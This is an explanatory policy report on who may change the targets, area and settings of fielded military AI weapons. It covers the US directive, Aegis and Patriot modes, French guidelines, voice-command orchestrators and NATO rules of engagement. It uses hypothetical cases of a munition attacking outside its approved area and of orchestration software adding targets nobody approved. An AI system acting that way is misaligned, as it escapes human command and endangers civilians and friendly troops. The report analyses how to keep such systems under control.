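# Changing the objectives of military AI systems already in service: who may do it and what review is required

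## What a fielded system's objectives are made of, and who can reach them

Military AI systems are weapons and software that use artificial intelligence for tasks such as recognising targets, steering a munition or recommending where to strike. Armed forces keep changing these systems after they enter service. For example, a commander may move the search area, or an analyst may add the signal of a previously unseen radar. Both change the system's objective, which is what people have set it to achieve or attack, and within what limits. Who may approve a change, and who must check it first, depends on which part of the system it affects.

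The main US rulebook for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons from design to use. One of the main distinctions it draws is whether a weapon has been fielded, meaning that the armed forces have made it available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the text to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is still the one to read. When the text changes, the secretary of defense must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days and give reasons, according to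 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and decision-support systems

The American definitions depend mainly on what a person decides and much less on how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A familiar example is Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and detects, attacks and destroys enemy radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it "arguably" autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means that a person can stop an engagement but the weapon does not need that person's consent to start one.

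A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to a target that a person has picked. Under the directive, a specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. Changing a weapon's instructions can therefore move it from semi-autonomous to autonomous use without any change to its code. This would happen if a weapon that already had the sensors and software to find tanks by itself were instructed to attack "any tank of that model in this valley" instead of "the tanks in that formation".

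Some uses of drones are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear under the present wording whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission under human supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Design choices and standing procedure, rather than technical limits, keep such a drone in the semi-autonomous class.

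Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for people to decide on, but does not itself apply force. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for targeting. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, made it a "program of record", a formal and continuing acquisition programme. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so on the ordinary reading it does not cover Maven.

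The Washington think tank CSIS thinks this is a mistake. Its *Defining Autonomy* argues that the lethal decision happens in the software that picks targets and directs munitions, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software. CSIS expects such software to work without an operator in the loop "soon", which concedes that people still decide today, so the proposal mostly affects later versions. Even now, though, if officers choose where to send a weapon from a list drawn up by software, a change to the software can change what the weapon attacks, even though the weapon itself hasn't changed since it was approved.

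### An invented munition

Little is public about American autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal ones. The directive requires three top Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, a process called senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review, and the publication later found it unclear whether any had done so since. It is therefore easier to follow an invented weapon through the rules than a real one.

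The example here, including its figures, is fictitious. The weapon is a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Senior reviewers have approved it as an autonomous weapon to attack mobile air-defence radars in open desert, inside a box of at most 400 square kilometres, for at most 40 minutes. An operator draws the box on a map before launch. Once in the air, the munition selects and attacks radars without further input. At headquarters, a separate decision-support program scores sensor reports and nominates suspected radars, and officers use the nominations to decide where to send the munition. The company that built the munition can reach its software over a remote link.

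Its objective is spread over six layers:

| Layer | What it holds for the invented munition |
|---|---|
| Mission order | Destroy the radars that threaten tonight's flights over one stretch of desert |
| Rules of engagement | Attack only radars that have tracked friendly aircraft |
| Mission parameters | The corners of a 300-square-kilometre box, a search of 30 minutes, and a mode that limits attacks to radars recorded tracking friendly aircraft |
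| Data libraries | The signals and shapes of the enemy's mobile air-defence radars; maps of the desert |
| Software or trained model | The recognition model that compares sensor readings with the library, and the code that controls search and attack |
| Approved use | Mobile air-defence radars, open desert, 400 square kilometres, 40 minutes, and the software version that testers examined |

### Who can physically change each layer, and how fast

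The mission order and the rules of engagement are instructions to people, so changing either one does not by itself change the machine. A unit commander, the officer in charge of the troops who launch the munition, can change an order as quickly as they can send a radio message. Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority on when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. They usually come from higher up, so a unit commander must request changes, and the wait depends on how many headquarters the request must pass through. A munition already in the air keeps its launch settings until someone with a working data link alters them, so it may follow the old order for some minutes after the unit receives a new one.

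Mission parameters are the layer that the operator sets, and entering them at a control station takes minutes. They turn a commander's wishes into numbers the machine can use. The Department of Defense directive requires designers to build these weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise to break it off or get more input from the operator. It does not explicitly require the software to reject an entry beyond the approved limits. The design of the control station therefore determines whether the operator of the invented munition is able to draw a box of 600 square kilometres, whether or not the operator is authorized to.

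Adding an entry to the data library involves many more people. The best public record concerns the F-35 fighter, which is piloted but depends on the same kind of data layer. Its mission data file helps the aircraft's systems tell friend from foe by electromagnetic signature. Colonel Larry Fenner, who commanded the US Air Force wing responsible for this work, described how the file is updated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram*. Aircraft sensors record signals in flight. After landing, the data goes to reprogramming centres in the United States, where engineers work out what has changed and whether it matters enough for an update. If it does, they rebuild the file and send it back out. British and Australian squadrons prepare files for allied F-35s at the same Florida base, so an ally's own data layer may be built in the United States.

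This used to happen once or twice a year. A normal production run now takes about three months, according to NAVAIR's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2024), the US Navy aviation command's account of one rush job. A Marine squadron aboard the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* had orders to move to the Middle East earlier than planned. Navy and Air Force staff and civilian contractors put more than 100 intelligence updates and design features into a file in six weeks. The squadron had already been in the region for two weeks when the file arrived.

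Some systems can be updated much faster. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reports that in one exercise the same wing could update more than 30 Air Force systems about new threats within three hours, when quarterly updates had been the norm. But decades-old electronics with their own data formats need custom work that would be hard to fit into three hours, Breaking Defense notes. By 2025 the wing had sped up its cycle again and was serving several theatres at once, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

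At an air base, the maintenance crew then loads the file. The pilots who depend on the file neither write nor load it. A U.S. Air Force instruction for the 8th Fighter Wing sets crews an exercise goal of reprogramming the first aircraft within two hours of notification. The regular force, the Reserve and the Air National Guard must all follow the reprogramming procedures in a 63-page Department of the Air Force manual.

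The gap between how fast engineers can make a change and how fast officials can approve it is widest in software. In a trial described in the U.S. Air Force's *AFMC innovation team revolutionizes stealth fighter fleet*, a team flew a set of F-35 applications at one base, changed their threat data from another base, and flew them again in less than 24 hours. The threat data was simulated and the flights were tests, so the result shows how fast engineers can work, not how long a release for combat would take. By comparison, the office of the Pentagon's chief operational tester, DOT&E, approved a set of test-plan annexes for F-35 upgrades in November 2024, then required an extra document on the capabilities and test needs of one named software version, which it approved in October 2025. The Pentagon is also trying to write code faster. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted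 software development* that its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed procedures for AI-assisted "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026.

A trained model's behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit example data, so training it on new examples can change what it recognises as a radar without a programmer editing any rule. The White House memorandum uses the term "steerability" for the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. The directive makes the ability to change a weapon quickly a condition of approval. Testers have to confirm that its autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and before fielding they must show that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in good time.

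The approved use is recorded in documents, so it can change without the munition changing, and vice versa. The Department of Defense ties a senior approval to the system's algorithms, its intended missions, environments and targets, and the enemy countermeasures that the approvers expected. Only senior officials can widen the approved use, and the directive sets them no deadline. The enemy, though, can affect this layer from outside. If it introduces decoys that imitate a radar, the munition is unchanged, but the conditions under which testers found it reliable no longer hold. The directive therefore requires the owning organisation (the military department or command that acquires a weapon and is responsible for its design and upkeep) to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.

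### The people who approve and check

The theatre commander, whom Americans call a combatant commander, ranks above the unit commander, usually with other headquarters in between. This senior officer is in charge of all US forces in a region, or for one function such as special operations. Combatant commanders have wide authority over how forces use a weapon, but they do not control its design and have almost no authority over its software. The directive requires them to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons consistently with their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval.

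The software belongs to the owning organisation, whose programme office manages the contract, versions and upgrades day to day. The contractor's engineers usually write the code and train the models, and may be the only people who fully understand them. Users can be far removed from this work. Colonel Fenner told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he could argue for a tool that would speed up his wing's work but could not buy it, because he had no part in acquisition.

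Developmental testers look for faults while engineers are still building the weapon, and operational testers try it in realistic conditions with the sort of people who will use it. The services run most of these tests, and Pentagon officials set standards and oversee them. Military lawyers on a commander's staff advise on orders, rules of engagement and particular attacks. Military lawyers also carry out legal reviews, which are formal findings on whether forces can lawfully use a new or modified weapon at all. The organisation that owns the weapon must make sure the review happens.

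The senior officials come last and see the fewest cases. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds of senior review, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first round, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

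This division of labour is changing. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that in mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, which adds a manager on the acquisition side. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the planners want it to begin work by 1 October 2027 and are asking Congress to give it acquisition and "service-like" authorities. The new command needs legislation, but the planners' memo also says that without it the secretary can delegate the authorities already available. If the plan succeeds, one headquarters could both own autonomous weapons and direct their use. The directive already sets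 a precedent by giving the commander of US Special Operations Command the duties of an owner alongside those of a combatant commander.

The White House is most worried about contractors' physical reach into these systems. Its memorandum orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company "possesses the capability" to disable or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, a system that forces depend on. This covers what a company is able to do, not only what its contract permits, so for the invented munition it applies to the remote link.

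### Seven requests

The munition has been in service for some months when its users and its maker begin to ask for changes.

1. **Move and shrink the box.** The unit commander wants the search in another stretch of open desert, over a smaller area. The operator would enter new mission parameters.
2. **Attack any enemy radar.** Until now the rules of engagement have allowed attacks only on mobile air-defence radars that had tracked friendly aircraft. The commander wants to attack all of them, tracking or not.
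3. **Add launcher trucks and the edge of a town.** The enemy has parked the trucks that carry its missiles beside some houses. The library would need new signatures. Stretching the box to the houses would take the operator no longer than moving it across empty sand.
4. **Retrain every night on local data.** The unit's technicians want the recognition model to learn from whatever the day's flights recorded, so that each morning's model differs from the last.
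5. **Install a new recognition model for the same targets.** The contractor offers a replacement that it considers more accurate. The radars, the desert and the limits on area and time would stay as they are.
6. **Lower the threshold in the headquarters software.** The threshold is the score above which the program nominates something as a suspected radar. Staff officers think it is missing some and want a longer list. Nobody would touch the munition.
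7. **Let the contractor update or restrict the munition remotely.** The company wants to use its link to send fixes directly, and to block uses that it considers unsafe.

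## Changes within the approved limits by a commander, an operator or the system itself

Forces adjust their weapons for almost every mission, and most of these changes need no new approval of the weapon itself. The commander gives an order, the operator enters it, and the weapon uses the new settings. A change can go ahead without new approval only if it stays within the approved limits, meaning the targets, missions, environments and software version for which the weapon passed its tests and reviews. Some weapons can also change their own plans in flight, and it is harder to decide how far they may go before a person must intervene again.

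### What commanders and operators may adjust

The Department of Defense directive sets general requirements rather than listing the settings that a commander may change during an operation. The weapon must stay within the limits its users intend, or else stop or ask the operator for input (paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b)), and combatant commanders must use it as approved (paragraph 2.12.a). People therefore choose the values for each mission within the approved limits.

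The 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense directive mentioned only limits on time. The 2023 edition added area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so the directive now covers a badly drawn search area as well as a search that runs too long. It also slightly weakened the standard for testing and training, which must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will stay within the limits, rather than "ensure" that they do.

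Applied to the invented munition, the two duties give roughly this division:

| Setting | A commander's order is enough for | It is not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Any box of open desert up to 400 square kilometres | A larger box, or one that takes in houses |
| Time | Any search up to 40 minutes | A longer search |
| Target group | A narrower group, such as the radars of one enemy battery | Anything other than mobile air-defence radars |
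| Mode | Any mode that testers examined and the approval covers | A mode that nobody has tested |
| Hold fire, abort | Any use, at any moment | (no case) |

The table covers only the approval of the weapon. Rules of engagement may forbid a value that the approval would allow.

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. A typing error can therefore cause one even when the software works exactly as its engineers built it. For example, an operator might swap two digits in the coordinates for a corner of the box, and the munition would then destroy a radar ten kilometres from the area anyone meant it to search.

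Hold-fire and abort commands need no approval because they only reduce what the weapon does. A hold-fire order stops new attacks while the invented munition keeps circling, and an abort ends its mission. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and repeats the Pentagon's principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that shows unintended behaviour. But an autonomous weapon does not have to have an operator supervising it, and an enemy can jam a data link. If the munition's link fails, the time limit entered before launch may be the only thing that ends its search.

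An operator can also change only what the designers made changeable. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, argues that once a system is fielded "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed", and recommends that officials certify the design before the contract is awarded. The argument is right about the controls themselves, since a commander cannot order an operator to set an end time if the control station has no field for one. But it understates how much a setting can do, as the two air-defence systems below show.

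### Aegis: rules prepared before the attack

Air defence has used settings of this kind the longest, because an incoming missile leaves little time for decisions. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the American push to automate air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack from the air. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, is part of that effort. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system that covers everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets.

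Crews adjust Aegis through doctrine statements, which are preset rules that set the system's response to radar contacts that fit a given description. A hypothetical rule might have the system recommend firing a missile at any unidentified object that is closer than a certain distance, below a certain height and above a certain speed. Changing the rule so that the system fires the missile itself would remove a human decision from the engagement without requiring any change to the code.

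The Navy's specification for the manuals of ship combat systems, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, covers the same activity under the name "doctrine management", without referring to Aegis in particular. It describes people manually inserting doctrine into the combat system to adjust and select its automatic reactions to threats and surroundings. Doctrine can also determine which weapon the ship uses and how many missiles it fires at once. For electronic warfare, the specification requires the manual to describe an engagement in manual mode and good conditions first, and then to explain what changes in automatic or semi-automatic mode, against other kinds of threat, or when part of the combat system has failed. A crew that has read the manual should therefore know how a mode behaves before choosing it.

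Official public documents give much less detail on who drafts a particular doctrine statement and how the crew tests it. The captain is responsible for the ship's weapons, so the captain, or an officer with delegated authority, activates any rule that lets the system fire without further consent. The technical checks are better documented. Under U.S. Navy job standards from 2025, junior Aegis technicians keep the system status logs, and those one grade higher verify status data and supervise software installations and updates. These technicians can confirm that the equipment works and that the right software version is running. Someone who understands the tactical situation has to check separately whether a rule expresses what the captain wants.

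That check has to cover all the active rules together, because rules that are sensible alone can conflict. One rule might protect a corridor used by airliners while another has the system engage anything fast, low and unidentified. The crew needs to know which rule takes priority when a contact fits both.

### Patriot: one system, two modes

Crews of Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can choose between semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and recommends engagements, but an operator has to give the command to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. ARI counts both Patriot and Aegis among the systems that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. Under the directive's definitions, switching modes can change the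 same launcher, running the same software, from a semi-autonomous system to an autonomous one supervised by an operator.

Several levels of command contribute to the setting. The senior air-defence commander in a region decides how freely units may fire, the commanders below turn this into instructions for each battery, and the crew in the battery's control station selects the mode. To check the setting, the crew first compares the mode shown on the console with the mode in the order. It also has to consider whether the software's criteria for telling friend from enemy suit the local airspace, because a battery in the correct mode can still fire at the wrong target. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

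Air defenders already use three terms for how freely a unit may fire. Under "weapons free" it may engage anything it has not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. An opinion piece, The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, proposes the same settings for autonomous weapons generally. It would accept the freer ones against missiles too fast for people to react to, but require "weapons hold" in a crowded city, with a person authorising each engagement. One advantage is that troops know the terms and can change the setting in seconds. However, the directive does not use these terms, and a setting cannot make up for missing tests. If a weapon has never been tested in a city, selecting "weapons hold" does not make it suitable for use there.

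Paragraph 2.12.c of the directive also forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the categories exempt from senior review unless they have specific approval. One exempt category is the supervised defence of bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are equipment rather than people. This exemption allows a captain to let the system fire automatically at missiles coming towards the ship, but it does not cover using the same automation to hunt for targets along an enemy coast.

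### Route, target and task

People make all the changes described so far. A weapon with enough onboard software can also revise its own plan, and three kinds of self-revision need separate treatment.

Re-planning a route is the least controversial change. On 19 November 2026 the American company Near Earth Autonomy flew a Black Hawk helicopter in Tennessee that avoided obstacles by itself, both in flight and on landing. The helicopter also took on a new task in mid-flight, but under the supervision of a remote operator, according to Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026). The same arrangement, in which the machine chooses the route and a person oversees any change of task, suits a weapon, provided that the new route respects the limits of the mission. A munition that avoids a sandstorm by flying over a town its commander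 had told it to avoid has broken those limits.

Under the US definition, an autonomous weapon can itself choose among permitted targets. If the hypothetical munition finds two radars in its assigned area and attacks the nearer one, it has done what the reviewers approved. If a semi-autonomous weapon switched to a radar that the operator had not selected, that would be a fault.

Altering the task means changing what the weapon may attack, where or for how long. Suppose the munition has searched for 20 minutes without success when its sensors pick up a radar three kilometres outside the box. Pursuing it may well serve the commander's purpose, since that radar could threaten the same flights. But nobody has checked what else is in that area, and the commander may have drawn the edge of the box to keep the munition away from friendly troops. Under the directive, the munition must stay inside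 the box or obtain more input.

### The French answer

France has drawn this line more explicitly than the United States. In January 2020 its armed forces minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, about lethal autonomous weapons. The committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) separates weapons by whether they can change their own rules. A "lethal autonomous weapon system" can change its rules of operation, particularly those on engaging targets, and so depart from the framework that people set for it. The committee endorsed the French government's decision to renounce such weapons. A "partially autonomous" weapon may identify and attack targets by itself, but only within limits of time, space and circumstance that the military command has set. The invented munition, which is fully autonomous in American terms, would be partially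 autonomous in France if it also had the safeguards against failure and misuse that the committee requires.

Based on this distinction, the committee's guidelines call for the command to set a framework for every mission that states the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon should be unable to leave this framework unless the chain of command steps in. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission. Even in an emergency, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly validate any new framework. One weapon may not give another a mission that departs from the original framework unless the chain of command has validated it first. The committee also wants machine learning to happen only while the weapon is offline, so that people control both the data and the resulting changes.

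Under Guideline 18, the command "may legitimately modify an assigned mission", but changing a weapon's field of employment requires a regulated technical and operational process. Moving the invented munition's box across the desert modifies its mission, while sending the munition into a town changes its field of employment and therefore requires that process.

The committee writes in the opinion, however, that it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which overriding the specifications would bring an operational advantage and so be acceptable to the command. This is hard to reconcile with denying the weapon any capacity to depart from its framework. The two positions are compatible if an officer approves each departure when it arises. If an officer could approve departures in advance, the weapon could depart from its framework without an officer's decision at the time, which the committee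 rejects.

The opinion is advice, but the government has built on it. France (2021) proposed, in a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, that humans should always define and validate the rules of use, the rules of engagement and a precise framework for the mission. The French Defence Ethics Committee's later *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) extended the approach to military AI in general. It would let the command and its delegates adjust the level of automation to the circumstances, with decisions taken at the appropriate level and then reported upwards. It also limits each system to clearly defined uses for which it has been tested and approved.

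Under both the French and American texts, the munition may not attack the radar three kilometres outside the box without human permission. The American directive requires further input from an operator, who cannot properly permit more than the commander has authorised, while the French guideline requires permission from the chain of command. The French committee would also reject any weapon that could enlarge its own box. The directive contains no such ban, so American officials could in principle approve one if commanders intended it to have that freedom and it passed the reviews.

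### Orders in plain language

All of this depends on someone having written the limits down as numbers. The Pentagon is now paying for software that would work them out from ordinary speech. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a body under US Special Operations Command. The contest offers up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution", according to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the warfare group, wanted people to command by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He added that the human must always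 understand what the system is doing and why.

The contest had five phases over six months, from software development to real-world tests, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results after the contest ended. Until then, outsiders cannot use the contest's results to judge how often such software misreads an order.

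OpenAI has tried to limit its role in a US drone swarm trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority.

Translating a commander's order into instructions for drones can require decisions that the commander has not made. Suppose a commander says, "Keep their radars off tonight's route until two, and stay clear of the village." Before a drone can act on this, the translation has to specify how wide the route is, how many kilometres count as clear, and whether "two" is local time or the universal time that military planners often use. It also has to specify whether keeping the radars "off" the route means destroying them, jamming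 them or only watching them. Each of these decisions changes what the drones may attack. A system with no targeting authority can still set the target area by turning "the village" into coordinates.

A workable rule is to treat the last version of the task that a responsible person saw and accepted as the order. If the software shows a box on the map, an end time, a distance from the village and the word "destroy", and the commander confirms them, those values are part of the order, even though the software proposed them. Anything the software fills in without showing anyone is its own interpretation. Nobody can confirm every instruction to dozens of drones, so the display has to put first the limits on where the swarm may attack, what it may attack, until when, and what it must avoid.

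A system can keep interpreting its orders after launch. Scout AI, an American company, advertises an orchestrator called Fury that gives each vehicle its task in natural language. When one drone identifies the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others, adjusts their tasks and arranges the follow-on actions while a person supervises. The company says Fury enforces constraints such as timing and "operational authorities" by issuing "updated intent" to the vehicles. The phrase leaves unclear who decides. An update that only tells a second drone to arrive five minutes later is re-planning, but one that adds a target the commander never accepted is a new order written by the software, and the French committee would want the chain of command to validate it first.

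Checking the translated order before anyone sends it would help. A 2020 Naval Postgraduate School project, which predates the current voice systems, aimed to use formal logic to test whether human-approved mission orders for robots were precise, unambiguous and free of contradictions. The project's slides give the example of a robot tracking a lifeboat. Each step has defined exits for success, failure and exceptions, and human controllers can designate the next task through orders or presets. Such a check would catch an order to both stay out of a zone and search it, but not an order in which the software had picked the wrong village.

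### Request 1: move and shrink the box

The unit commander wants the hypothetical munition to search a smaller area in another stretch of open desert. This is an ordinary change of mission parameters, because the targets, the kind of terrain and the software stay the same, and the new search area is below the limit of 400 square kilometres. The commander may order the change and the operator may enter it without a new senior review or a new legal review of the weapon.

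The answer depends on facts about the new area, which the staff have to check. It must be open desert, without a camp or a road full of lorries that the old box did not have. The maps loaded on the munition must cover it. If intelligence reports a new type of decoy there, the owning organisation needs to know before launch. If another unit is responsible for that ground or has troops on it, the commander needs that unit's agreement or an order from the headquarters above both. The rules of engagement still apply, so the munition may attack only radars that have tracked friendly aircraft.

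A commander who shrinks a munition's search area may also have to shorten the search to reduce the risk of a mistake. If the commander halves the area from 300 to 150 square kilometres but leaves the search time at 30 minutes, the munition will pass over each square kilometre about twice as often. The total risk then stays about the same, assuming that every look at a harmless object carries its own small risk of a mistake and that such objects are equally common in both areas.

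If the munition is already in the air, the operator has to send the new search area over the data link and wait for confirmation that the munition has accepted it. Until then, everyone must assume that the munition is still searching the old area. If no confirmation comes, friendly troops should stay out of both areas until the search time has run out.

### Before the new settings take effect

The directive requires understandable controls and clear feedback on the weapon's status, but leaves training and local procedure to determine how entries are checked. A careful unit has a second person compare the new values with the commander's order. This person should use the order itself, not the operator's notes, or neither of them will catch a copying mistake.

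The operator then reads the corners of the box, the search time, the targets and the mode back to the commander from the display. This read-back matters even more with plain-language software. The operator should read out the numbers the software produced, because repeating the commander's own sentence would not show whether the software had interpreted it correctly.

Each change gets an expiry time, after which the old settings return or the munition stops searching. The unit should choose in advance which will happen, since returning to an old search area could be dangerous if troops have moved into it. The operator logs the old and new values, the time, the software version, who gave the order and who checked it. If the munition later hits the wrong target, investigators can use that entry to tell a bad order from a typing error or a software fault.

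## Changing the rules of engagement, and how NATO and its members share the authority

The commander who moved the munition's search box did so without changing the rules of engagement. Request 2 needs new rules, which a unit commander can ask for but cannot approve. Political leaders have that authority, according to an article in Small Wars Journal, and in an alliance several governments share it. Once they have agreed on the wording, somebody still has to turn it into settings that a weapon can apply.

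### The American procedure

US forces have standing rules of engagement that apply by default to operations abroad. The publicly known edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005). Its full text is secret, so the US Army's guide for its lawyers, the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), can print only extracts.

The standing rules deal largely with self-defence. Commanders add supplemental measures for a particular operation, which permit or restrict specific weapons, targets or tactics. *Purpose and Scope*, a published extract from the rules, allows for these additions and makes unit commanders responsible for training their people on when to use force in self-defence.

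A unit commander who wants a new measure sends a request up the chain of command, usually after talking to a military lawyer. The combatant commander can approve many measures for the whole region. The secretary of defense keeps the authority to approve others, and those requests go to the Pentagon through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Commanders can delegate only powers they hold themselves, so a combatant commander cannot delegate a decision that the secretary has kept.

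The power to declare an enemy force hostile matters most for request 2. Only a few senior officials have it, and the details are secret. Once they declare a force hostile, troops may attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a threatening act.

Tightening the rules is easier because a commander at any level may do it, but the chain of command must tell the secretary about restrictions on rules the secretary approved.

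### From a NATO commander's request to an order

NATO's real rules of engagement are secret too. The best public guide to how multinational forces write and change such rules is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a teaching text by British, Canadian, Australian and American military lawyers and officers. It describes three standard messages, which NATO also uses: a request, an authorisation and an implementation order. The handbook has no official force. The US Naval War College has since published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* for the same purpose.

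In a NATO operation, a change takes roughly this path:

1. A commander sends a request with the full text of each new rule. It must explain why the force needs the rule and what will happen if the answer is no.
2. Each headquarters above considers the request. If the rule is new to the operation, it goes through the Supreme Allied Commander Europe to NATO headquarters in Brussels.
3. The North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, approves or refuses it on military advice. The council decides by consensus, so one government can block a rule.
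4. The authorisation goes back down the chain. Each commander issues an implementation order, which may add restrictions or hold some of the new rules back.
5. Each nation checks the order against its own law and policy before its forces act on it.

Each message carries the complete list of rules in force, so a unit needs to keep only the latest one.

The handbook gives the example of an invented naval force enforcing sanctions. The force's commander asks for permission to use force against ships that interfere with the mission, and to enter a neighbouring state's waters to stop smugglers. The higher commander grants the first request but refuses the second because the UN secretary-general is negotiating. A higher commander can therefore refuse a request for reasons unrelated to the weapon or the target.

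Senior commanders can also approve a rule but keep the decision to use it. Cole and colleagues call this a retained rule. It has no effect until the named commander activates it, either for a single case or for a set period, area or mission. Once an autonomous weapon such as the invented munition is in the air, nobody can ask the senior commander about each radar before the attack. The commander would instead have to approve each launch or require a mode in which the operator confirms every target.

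American and multinational rules can also differ in how they treat actions they do not mention. The US standing rules are broadly permissive. For an assigned mission, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it or a senior official has reserved it. Under the Sanremo handbook, by contrast, commanders must assume that they have no authority beyond self-defence for an action the rules do not mention. An engineer building a control station has to know which approach applies, because an empty field could mean "allowed" in one force and "forbidden" in the other.

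### National caveats

A caveat is a limit that a government places on what NATO commanders may do with its forces. Some caveats come from national law, such as a country's restrictions on using deadly force to protect property. Others come from policy, as a government may accept less harm to civilians than the law of war allows, or keep its troops out of certain tasks.

Cole and colleagues recommend a chart showing which nation's forces may do what. Their sample chart covers four imaginary navies. Two may fire to disable a ship, and one of those needs permission from higher authority each time. Only one of the four may board a ship that refuses to cooperate. The multinational commander uses the chart to pick a unit that can carry out a given task.

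A multinational commander would need the same chart for weapons that store their rules as settings. If four nations flew the invented munition under one NATO operation, the council's rule could produce four different configurations. Copying a mission file from one nation's control station to another's would then copy the wrong caveats along with the coordinates. The handbook asks nations to share their restrictions only "whenever feasible", so the commander may never learn of some of them.

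National laws also differ on when the right to self-defence begins, whether it covers other nations' units, and whether a commander may limit it. Some nations treat "hostile intent" as a question of self-defence, and others connect it with accomplishing the mission. Two allied crews could therefore interpret the same order differently and reach different decisions about the same aircraft.

### Turning a written rule into a setting

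Parts of a written rule are easy to convert into code. Many rules in the Sanremo handbook contain the word "SPECIFY" where drafters must fill in an area, a range, a type of weapon or a nationality. One rule permits attacks on declared hostile forces inside a stated area. Another lists 13 ways of identifying a target, from eyesight to intercepted signals, and lets drafters require a particular number or combination. A programmer can code a requirement such as "intercepted signal plus thermal image" almost word for word. Drafters can also forbid using information from a named source, and headquarters software could apply this by ignoring that source's reports.

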